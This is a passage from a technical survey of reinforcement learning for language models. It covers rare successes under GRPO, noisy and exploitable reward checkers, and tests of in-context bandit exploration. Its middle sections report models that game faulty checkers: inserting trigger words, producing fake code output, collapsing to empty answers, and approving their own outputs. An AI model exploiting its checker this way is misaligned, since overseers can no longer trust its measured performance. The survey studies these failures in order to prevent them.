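The SignBalance method gives every success the same weight. It raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%. But accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, where guessing rarely helps, so giving rare successes more weight may be useful there.

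### More attempts or easier tasks

*BroRL* (2025) argues for making many more attempts per task. In its simulations, larger groups of attempts made updates more stable and prevented the total probability of correct answers from dropping during training. But at a very low pass rate p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains any success is only about Gp, as Li and colleagues note. Doubling the group size then doubles both the number of attempts and the share of groups with a success, and most of those groups still contain only one. Larger groups make better use of each attempt only once several successes per group are likely.

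Another remedy is to train on tasks the model solves about half the time. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's update is largest when half the attempts succeed. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares this with learning from raw rewards, where the useful signal is proportional to p(1 − p) for a pass rate p. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the signal to √(p(1 − p)), so it falls more slowly as p moves away from one half. At a pass rate of 10%, the signal is 36% of its maximum with raw rewards and 60% with GRPO. At 1%, it is 4% with raw rewards and 20% with GRPO.

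Liu and colleagues used the square-root formula to weight tasks in a different training method, which gives feedback on every word or word fragment. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on one model and 1.8 on another.

Other developers drop tasks whose pass rates fall outside a chosen range. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a range of 20% to 80%, measured during training. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept tasks with initial pass rates of 20% to 50% and scored 71.2 on a set of hard prompts. Removing the filter lowered the score by 6.8 points, while ranges of 10–30% and 40–60% each lowered it by only about 1 point. The 10–30% range also left less than half as many tasks, so its lower score may be due to having less data.

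A filter needs an estimate of the pass rate, and that estimate is noisy. A task with a true pass rate of 10% has a 19% chance of showing a rate between 20% and 50% in eight attempts. Filtering also postpones the hard tasks, so it relies on practice with moderate tasks to raise the pass rate on hard ones. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) found evidence that it can. The system chose practice problems similar to its target tasks. One model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 23% to 42%, compared with 38% after training on randomly chosen problems.

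### Denser rewards and their bias

A *dense* reward gives partial credit, so it can rank attempts that all fail. Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a scoring guide for a language model. They combined the model's score with a measure of how well the search found the answer. Attempts received different rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass/fail reward. The share of searches with an answer among the top three results improved by up to 6%.

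This result is weaker evidence about learning from rare rewards than it seems. If 18% of groups failed entirely and 6.5% were mixed, about three-quarters succeeded entirely, assuming both figures describe the same training conditions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from ranking successful attempts.

The main objection to dense rewards is that they reduce variance but add bias. Suppose two approaches have pass rates of 1% and 1.2%, but a partial-credit score separates them by 0.1 with a noise level of 0.2. Choosing between them takes about 22 samples of each using the score, instead of 14,700 using pass rates. But if the score favours the approach with the lower pass rate, more samples make the learner more likely to choose the wrong one. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

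Adding rewards does not change which behaviour is best if the extra reward at each step is the change in some measure of progress, and that measure has the same value at the end of every attempt. The extra rewards then add up to the same total whatever the learner does. But GRPO scores whole attempts, so this constant total cancels and a group of failures still gives no signal. To learn from such a group, GRPO needs a reward that is higher for some failures than for others, and that reward measures something other than passing.

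Verma addresses this by making the other parts of the reward depend on correctness. Bansal and colleagues reduce the search score of rewrites that lose the question's meaning, and penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point. The more strictly a reward depends on correctness, the less it distinguishes between failures, so an operator has to give up some of the extra signal to limit the bias.

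Even when the reward is accurate, the way a learner uses its attempts can also introduce bias. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let a model revise its first attempt after reading written criticism, then trained it to produce the revised answer without the criticism. An unbiased update must weight each revision by its probability without the criticism divided by its probability with it. For a long answer, this weight is the product of many per-token ratios, so a few revisions can get enormous weights. Leaving the weights out biases the update, but it made training more stable and improved the final results.

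This is evidence that some bias is worth accepting, but only the kind in Song and colleagues' experiments, where the model was still learning from a reward for the right thing. Verma's model was learning from a reward that no longer matched accuracy. Li and colleagues also helped a model succeed more often, by training it to recover from errors inserted into its reasoning. It imitated repairs it had written itself while looking at the correct version. It learned more efficiently from these than from a stronger model's repairs, which it was less likely to write on its own.

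### Moving towards a target

In ordinary policy gradient, the effect of a rare success depends on the step size, which can be too large or too small. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, first calculates how likely each attempt should become, then trains the model towards those probabilities. The target for attempt i is proportional to

(current probability) × exp(score),

using the same kind of group score as GRPO. If a group of eight equally likely attempts contains one success, the target raises that attempt's share of the group's probability from 12.5% to 75%. The update shrinks to zero as the model reaches this share, so it doesn't overshoot.

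Kaddour tested this on a small network that had to reverse a sequence of ten symbols, each with two possible values, and was rewarded only if the whole sequence was right. Random guessing succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and each update used 800 attempts. After training, the target method made errors in 7.4% of sequences and GRPO in 50.4%. A version with the same groups and scores but an ordinary policy gradient update made errors in more than 99%.

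On easier tasks, the methods performed about equally well. If every attempt in a group fails, the target equals the current probabilities and the model learns nothing, which also happens with GRPO. The method therefore makes better use of rare successes but doesn't produce more of them. It would also move the model just as far towards a lucky guess.

### When exploration collapses

Training can make a model more likely to succeed in a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in k attempts, a probability called *pass@k*. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its single-attempt pass rate rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its pass@8 fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. After training, making eight attempts instead of one solved few additional puzzles.

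They call this *exploration collapse*. It also happened in two other puzzles whose states were unfamiliar to the model. But both measures rose in a household simulation and an online shop, which were closer to the model's earlier training data.

The same thing happens in mathematics when training goes on too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its single-attempt pass rate on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain that most updates come from problems where pass@256 is already near 100%. If a problem has a pass rate of 1/8, for example, at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to solve it.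 Further training on such a problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers, which can lower pass@256 on other problems.

One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that the pass rate is 1/8. If the true rate is 1%, pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

Collapse also worsens GRPO's problem with empty groups. As a model's attempts at a task become more alike, they succeed or fail together more often, so fewer groups contain the mix of successes and failures that gives GRPO a signal. A rising single-attempt pass rate can hide this for a while, so operators should also track pass@k and the share of mixed groups.

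A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When they updated only on problems with no successes in the current group of attempts, pass@256 rose above its starting value on difficult benchmarks. These updates could only make the failed attempts less likely. GRPO would not make them, because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when every attempt fails.

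Ordinary GRPO training can also avoid collapse. With the practice problems that Hübotter and colleagues selected, pass@8 rose from 40% to 62% on the 2025 AIME and from 28% to 43% on a set of programming tasks.

In Sokoban, training the model before reinforcement learning helped most. Chen, Zhu and colleagues first trained it to describe the current state of the puzzle and predict the next one, using records of its own play. After reinforcement learning, it solved 59.8% of puzzles in one attempt and 69.5% within eight. When they instead rewarded accurate predictions during reinforcement learning, it solved 44.5% and 50.0%. They suspect that the extra reward interfered with the reward for solving the puzzle, which would be another drawback of making rewards denser.

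## Learning from an unreliable reward signal

In the previous section, correct attempts could be rare, but they always earned their reward. Many systems instead rely on a *checker* that makes mistakes. A short list of unit tests can pass a buggy program, a rule that compares text can reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a language model judge can approve an empty answer. An arm's *success rate*, the probability that an attempt is correct, then differs from its pass rate.

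### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a *random* error as one that depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a checker might reject a random 10% of correct answers. A *systematic* error also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as its format or a particular word.

Random errors affect every arm in the same way, so they leave the arms in the right order as long as the checker is better than chance, and more samples make up for the extra noise. A systematic error can favour one arm. If it adds a bias B to that arm's average reward, the average after n samples differs from the true mean by B plus a random amount of about σ/√n, and only the random amount shrinks as n grows. If the gap is 0.1 and the bias is 0.15 in favour of the worse arm, that arm appears better by 0.05, and more samples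 make the learner more certain that it is the better arm.

A learner that compares many arms also tends to pick the one its checker overrates most. This resembles the winner's curse, but fresh samples don't correct it because the checker repeats the same error.

### What random errors cost

Suppose a checker passes correct answers with probability TPR (the *true-positive rate*) and wrong answers with probability FPR (the *false-positive rate*). An arm with success rate c has the pass rate

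c·TPR + (1 − c)·FPR = FPR + J·c, where J = TPR − FPR.

Statisticians call J *Youden's index*. Two arms whose success rates differ by Δ have pass rates that differ by only JΔ. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner needs about 1/J² times as many if the variance of the rewards stays about the same. Regret grows by the same factor, because each of the additional samples of the worse arm still loses Δ.

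A checker that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so 1/J² is about 2. If two arms succeed 60% and 50% of the time, their pass rates are 62% and 55%. The table shows how many samples each arm needs for the chance of ranking them wrongly to be 5%. It also includes a checker with the same J that never passes a wrong answer.

| Success rates | Perfect checker | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2 | TPR 0.7, FPR 0 |
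|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 133 | 267 | 260 |
| 1.2% and 1% | 14,700 | 454,000 | 21,100 |

The factor of two holds in the first row but is far off when successes are rare. With a success rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 20%, only about 4% of passes are correct answers, and the rest add noise. False positives therefore harm learning far more than false negatives on tasks the learner rarely solves.

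At J = 0, every arm has the same pass rate, so no number of samples can tell the arms apart. When J is negative, arms with higher accuracy have lower pass rates. For example, a checker that passes 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones gives the two arms in the first row pass rates of 54% and 55%, so a good learner will reliably settle on the worse arm. An operator who knew that J was negative could correct this by reversing the rewards.

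All of this assumes that the checker has the same error rates for every arm. Suppose it still passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong answers from the arm that succeeds 60% of the time, but the other arm's wrong answers are more convincing. If the checker passes more than 34% of those, the worse arm has the higher pass rate, even though J is positive for both arms.

### Training with random errors

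*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies the bandit view to language models by treating each way of solving a problem as an arm. It derives that GRPO, which scores each attempt against its group, moves probability from wrong solutions to correct ones at a speed proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. Checker errors should therefore slow learning without changing its end point, as long as J is positive. The derivation averages over all possible attempts, so it leaves out the sampling noise that causes learning failures.

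They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem. They checked whether each program was correct with a full set of tests, then flipped the result at random with fixed probabilities. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems in one attempt.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
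|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted order, including the collapse below zero. The two rows with J = 0.3 also fit the calculation for rare successes. At the start of training, about 83% of the rewarded programs in the fourth row were wrong, while all of those in the third row were right.

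The runs were too short to show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. They also left out a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the learner settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull toward the original model, and a smaller J weakens the push. Rad and colleagues and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) both show that, with the penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

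Errors can also be distributed differently across attempts at the same overall rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared four such patterns on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, flipping test results with a probability of 10% in each pattern. The table shows the best validation reward, measured with accurate tests.

| What a single error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
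|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for the whole group of attempts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that flipped every result in a group did the least harm. Such an error reverses the sign of all the group's GRPO scores, but with a 10% flip rate the other 90% of groups are unaffected, so the average update still points in the right direction at 80% of its size. If attempts flip independently at the same rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one error, which changes the ranking within the group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

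Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at whole-group error rates up to 20%, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. It lost about 2 points at 30% and did much worse at 40%. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.651 with 10% whole-group errors and 0.658 without them, but it was not tested with any other error pattern.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tested the two kinds of checker error separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with a clean checker, 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8% when it passed 10% of wrong ones.

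### Errors a policy can exploit

J is an average over the model's current answers, and training changes those answers. Suppose a checker is accurate except that it passes any answer containing a certain phrase, and the phrase currently appears in 1% of wrong answers. J is then 0.99, but an arm that always uses the phrase passes 100% of the time, and no arm that solves the problems legitimately can have a higher pass rate.

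Egashira and colleagues built checkers like this for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Two models trained with an accurate checker improved from about 20% to 90%. When the checker also passed every answer containing "Certainly", training stalled at a lower accuracy, and the model mostly reasoned correctly and put the word at the start. When the checker passed answers containing "python" instead, the model learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

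Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average before training. Common phrases caused collapse when they appeared in worse answers and a plateau when they appeared in better ones. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers usually faded before the model could exploit them.

Lowering the checker's error rate can even reduce the model's accuracy. In one test, the checker passed answers that were close to the true value on either side. Passing only those on one side halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but lowered the final accuracy, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

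False negatives were much less harmful, because a model earns more reward by avoiding them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker.

Errors in real checkers can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to approve answers that began with a reasoning phrase, and 94% of the outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Plesner and colleagues trained a model separately with each of two judges that predicted test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best true reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it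 peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. They did only one run with each judge.

However, systematic errors don't always lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about 105 additional tests per problem instead. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so these errors never average out, and they inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than the other, and Zhang's analysis suggests the difference is probably no more than 0.75 points.

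The share of wrong programs among those rewarded was high from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training did not teach it to favor them, though a larger model or longer training might. Operators can identify problems prone to false rewards before training. Zhang sampled 16 attempts per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well where false rewards would occur during training.

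### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Rad and colleagues' theory, Plesner and colleagues' results and a mathematics experiment with even larger errors support using imperfect checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite this experiment, in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, giving J = 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. An imperfect checker can therefore be worthwhile if it is cheap enough to allow many more attempts for the same money.

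Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that noisy data harms learning. Earlier work had reported that a model learned well from a set of mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of those answers were correct. They removed these and trained a model on the rest. It scored 8 to 10% lower than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written reference answers for database queries. Training on the uncorrected set gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

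A wrong reference answer causes systematic errors in the reward. The checker rejects the correct answer every time and rewards one particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that question however many attempts the model makes. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the model itself had generated the wrong reference answers, so it could easily produce them again.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides mostly studied different errors, and that a checker's overall error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger its mistakes. This explains most of the conflict, but two results don't fit. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Another model gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from completely random rewards, although J was 0 and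 the theory predicts no gain. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. A result from one model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a checker is good enough.

### Repeated, combined and partial checks

Checking each answer several times and taking a majority vote raises J if the errors are independent. With a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, three checks raise the first to 0.972 and lower the second to 0.104. J rises from 0.70 to 0.87, and the extra samples needed fall from about 104% to 33%. Three checks cost three times as much as one, so at success rates near one half, voting saves money only if producing an attempt costs more than about 2.7 times as much as checking it once.

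Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their votes helps less than it would if their errors were independent. According to Gupta and Joshi, the combined votes of nine leading language models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Repeating a deterministic test adds no information.

Combining different kinds of checker can work better. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model that rechecks answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step, but the small model's false-positive rate is unknown and could offset most of the benefit. Suppose the rules pass 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the second checker recovers 80% of the wrongly rejected answers but also passes 10% of the wrong ones. J then rises only from 0.86 to 0.87, and the model being trained can now exploit the false positives.

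Soft scores give partial credit instead of a single verdict. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) splits each instruction into a checklist of K requirements, has a language model judge each one, and uses the share it accepts as the reward. If the judge's errors are independent, averaging reduces the variance of its noise to at most 1/(4K). The method improved performance on an instruction-following test by up to 11.1 points.

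Partial credit also narrows the reward gap between a complete answer and one that misses a single requirement. If the judge is wrong about each requirement 10% of the time, four requirements give a gap of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.15. With 16 requirements, the noise level halves to 0.075, but the gap falls to 0.05. A long checklist is therefore good at separating poor answers from decent ones but worse at separating decent answers from complete ones.

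Dash and colleagues also let the model judge its own answers. Without safeguards, it learned to approve nearly everything, and its true score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising indiscriminate approval reduced the problem.

### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, an operator can remove the average effect of random errors by replacing each reward r with

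(r − FPR)/J.

With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29, and the average corrected reward equals the success rate. The correction scales the gap back to its full size but scales the noise by the same factor, so the learner still needs about 1/J² times as many samples to rank two arms.

In GRPO, the correction alone has no effect because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. The resulting larger updates balance the penalty for moving away from the original model. With real judges on school mathematics problems, correction raised the accuracy of small models by about 2 to 7 points. On programming tasks, where the judge passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

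The operator first has to estimate J from answers known to be right or wrong, and the number required also grows as 1/J². Estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 answers of each kind if J is 0.7 and 22,000 if J is 0.2, according to El Mansouri and colleagues' bound. The method also assumes that errors are random. Zhu and Kang found that when half the reference answers were wrong, neither a similar correction nor several other improvements to GRPO did better than plain GRPO, which scored more than 3 points lower than training on clean data.

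When only a checker's rejections are reliable, a learner can learn from those alone. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that on three sets of programming problems, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of those that passed. Their method makes rejected answers less likely and gives no direct reward to accepted ones. It ignores groups of answers that all fail, because they don't show what the model should do instead.

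On one set of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 67% within 512 attempts, compared with 49% after GRPO and 51% before training. In a single attempt, it solved only 27%, compared with 37% after GRPO. The method helps the model find a solution over many attempts but doesn't teach it to try the right one first. It also needs a checker that catches most failures. On olympiad problems, where a language-model checker flagged only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, the gains were small.

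None of these methods reliably stops a model from exploiting a checker. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker once every ten steps, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required an accurate checker every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the phrase that triggered the faulty checker's error and combined it with correct reasoning.

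Occasional accurate checks also show whether J is changing. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If it passed 90% of correct answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and the number of samples needed would rise from about 3 times to about 200 times the number needed with a perfect checker. An estimate of J made before training can therefore be far too high by the end, so the operator has to repeat it on the model's latest answers.

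## Testing whether a learner explores enough

An accurate checker doesn't help a learner that has stopped trying the best arm. An operator can judge that risk from the exploration bonus in a UCB rule or the step size in policy gradient. A language model can also play a bandit *in context*, reading a description of the arms and the rewards so far and replying with its next choice while its weights stay fixed. It has no bonus or step size to inspect, so the operator has to judge the risk from its choices.

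### Why short-run averages mislead

Suppose a learner gets stuck on the worse of two arms in 10% of runs, and the gap is 0.1. Over 100 rounds, each stuck run loses 10 units of expected reward, which adds only 1 to the average regret. A learner that explores properly can easily lose more than that by testing the worse arm. Over 10,000 rounds, the stuck runs add 100 to the average regret.

A learner can earn a high median reward even if it often explores too little, as an early test of GPT-4 shows. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, one arm succeeded 60% of the time and four others 40%, and each run lasted 100 rounds. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's median reward was 0.63, on a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse arm and 1 means always choosing the best. The UCB rule got 0.55 and Thompson sampling 0.47. But GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of five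 of its ten runs, compared with 2% of runs for the UCB rule and 1% for Thompson sampling.

The rewards are also very noisy. Chance alone gives the total reward of a 100-round run a standard deviation of about 5, and always choosing the best arm earns only 20 more on average than always choosing a worse one.

### Four measures

*Suffix failure frequency* at round t, the most direct sign of a learning failure, is the share of runs in which the learner never chooses the best arm from round t to the end. Testers usually set t to half the run length. Good learners also fail this way in a few runs, so the frequency needs to be compared with that of UCB or Thompson sampling on the same problem.

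The *greedy share* is the fraction of rounds in which the learner chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far. A high share from the first rounds is a warning that the learner may be exploring too little, but it is not a fault later on, since a good learner also becomes greedy once it has enough evidence.

The *least-chosen arm's share* detects the opposite failure, where a learner keeps spreading its choices and never uses what it has learned. Multiplying this share by the number of arms gives 1 for a learner that chooses all arms equally often. In the GPT-4 test, this product was 0.41 and 0.49 for two prompts that asked for a probability for each arm, compared with 0.28 for Thompson sampling. GPT-4 had no suffix failures with these prompts, but it earned less reward than the standard algorithms.

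The fourth measure is a histogram of how often the learner chose the best arm in each run. A sound learner produces one peak, which moves right as runs get longer. Two peaks, one near zero and one near the full run length, mean that the learner commits early and is sometimes wrong. An average over runs doesn't show this, because a learner that commits to one arm at the start of each run and is right in half of the runs has the same average as one that chooses between two arms with equal probability in every round.

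### Choosing the gap, the run length and the number of runs

The tester has to know which arm is best, so the test needs simulated arms with chosen means. The gap should be small enough that the greedy rule often fails. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, one initial sample of each arm and ties broken at random, the greedy rule gets stuck on the worse arm in at least 26% of runs. With 0.75 and 0.25, the same calculation gives only 11%, so a learner that explores too little can still do well on the test.

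The run should be long enough for a good learner to find the best arm. Telling a mean reward of 0.6 from one of 0.4 with a 5% chance of error takes about 33 samples per arm, or 66 in total, so a run of 300 rounds leaves ample time to explore and then settle on an arm. Halving the gap to 0.1 would require runs about four times as long. The GPT-4 test had five arms, so sampling them equally would have taken about 160 rounds. Each run had only 100, which is one reason the rewards revealed so little.

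More runs give the tester a more precise estimate of the failure rate. The table shows 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions.

| Observed failure rate | 10 runs | 30 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–28% | 0–11% | 0–2% |
| 10% | 2–40% | 3–26% | 7–15% |
| 20% | 6–51% | 10–37% | 15–26% |
| 50% | 24–76% | 33–67% | 43–57% |

Thirty runs are too few to show that a learner rarely fails, though they can reveal one that fails often. A learner that fails in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of having no failures in 30. Testers often limit the number of runs because 30 runs of 300 rounds take 9,000 model calls. The standard algorithms take very little compute to simulate, so testers can run each one thousands of times.

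Details of the prompt can also distort the result. *Semantic Bandits* reports that the meanings of arm names bias a model's choices, so neutral labels are safer. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found that DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 almost always chose the first-named option, X, in the first round. X was also the better arm in their test with unequal arms, so part of the models' success may have come from this bias. The tester should assign the best arm to a random position in every run.

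### Tests from 2024 and 2025

The GPT-4 experiment belonged to a larger study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 that tested up to 72 combinations of prompt and settings per model. Only one combination led to good exploration. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, gave each arm's count and average instead of the raw history, and had the model reason step by step before choosing. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, its suffix failure rate was 3%, compared with 12% when the model saw the raw history and 47% for the greedy rule. Longer runs did not prevent these failures with the basic prompt, which failed in over 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds.

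Later work found similar behaviour in other models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that models of all three sizes tested stopped trying new arms after about ten steps. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms when the gap was at least 0.4 but struggled at 0.2. Models also did better when the prompt told them to find out which arm was best than when it only told them to maximise reward.

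A model can fail such a test without being a poor explorer, because it may misread the history. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploitation and exploration separately. In the exploitation test, a model saw the raw rewards of five arms and had to name the one with the highest average. GPT-5-mini was always right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made many mistakes, especially with long histories and small differences, which partly explains their earlier failures. In the exploration test, models suggested a few promising candidates from a very large set, such as possible titles for a paper, and did much better than methods without a language model. The exploration test doesn't measure whether a model returns to an arm after a bad start. The exploitation test is still an easy first step, and if a model fails it, an operator should calculate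 the averages for the model before testing how it explores.

### Training on bandits

Training a model on bandit problems can raise its average reward while making it more likely to abandon the best arm. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on runs of 50 rounds with five Gaussian arms and σ = 1. They tested it on 64 runs of 300 rounds. The last column shows how often a learner never chose the best arm after round 150.

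| Learner | Average reward | Greedy share | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 98% | 25.0% |
| UCB rule | 1.04 | 95% | 4.7% |
| Model before training | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Model trained on the arms' rewards | 1.01 | 92% | 4.7% |
| Model rewarded for matching the UCB rule | 1.05 | 97% | 9.4% |

The model rewarded for matching the UCB rule earned slightly more than the rule itself but had suffix failures in six runs, compared with three for the rule. That difference could easily be chance. The rise from zero failures to six is stronger evidence, since a difference at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time if the true rates were equal. The histogram of best-arm choices also changed from one peak to two.

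The cause may be the formula in the model's written reasoning. In 98% of cases it resembled the UCB rule's, but its bonus depended only on how often the model had sampled that arm. Unlike the UCB rule's bonus, this one doesn't grow while the model isn't sampling an arm, so it has the same weakness as a fixed margin of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues explain that the UCB rule mostly chooses the leading arm late in a run, so the model could earn most of its training reward by doing the same.

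### Tests from 2026

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked a model to send each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, the prompt included each assistant's record and a note that one with few attempts might be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were each run 30 times. For all three, the histogram of how often a run chose the better assistant had two peaks, with many runs near 0 or 50. The UCB rule's histogram had one peak, towards the better assistant. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models in several other settings.

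Choi and colleagues also tested remedies on the Qwen model, which had to choose between assistants with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. They counted a run as a failure if the model chose the worse assistant in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt, 50% of runs failed. Giving the model the UCB formula reduced this to 23%, and giving it the calculated UCB scores reduced it to zero. With the scores, regret was 9.9, almost the same as the 9.8 for the UCB rule alone. An operator who can calculate the scores could therefore let the UCB rule choose directly, unless the model would add other information.

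Wang and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100 rounds for each setting, so their failure rates are much more precise. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, 90% to 97% of runs at the least random setting used one arm for at least 80% of rounds. Sticking to one of two equal arms loses no reward, but a learner that commits so firmly without evidence is likely to do the same when the arms differ. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not solve this well. With arms that gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time, Gemini-2.5 chose the better one in 98% of rounds at the lowest temperature and 65% at the highest.

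Learners can commit too early even when feedback has no noise. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models three search tasks with exact feedback and mediocre solutions that were easy to find. In one task, the model looked for the highest reward in a branching tree. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found a reward worth 58% of the maximum, while a simple rule that sampled at random but favored promising branches reached 94%. Splitting the queries among several independent attempts improved the models' results, although this could not help a learner that already used its queries optimally.

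*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests more recent models on a task closer to laboratory work. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, and was scored on the true value of its final choice. This is best-arm identification with a fixed budget, except that similar candidates tend to have similar values. The table shows how much of the budget each model used for repeat measurements in a simulated problem, and the value of its final choice in that problem and in one built from real protein data. The highest possible value is 8.76 in both.

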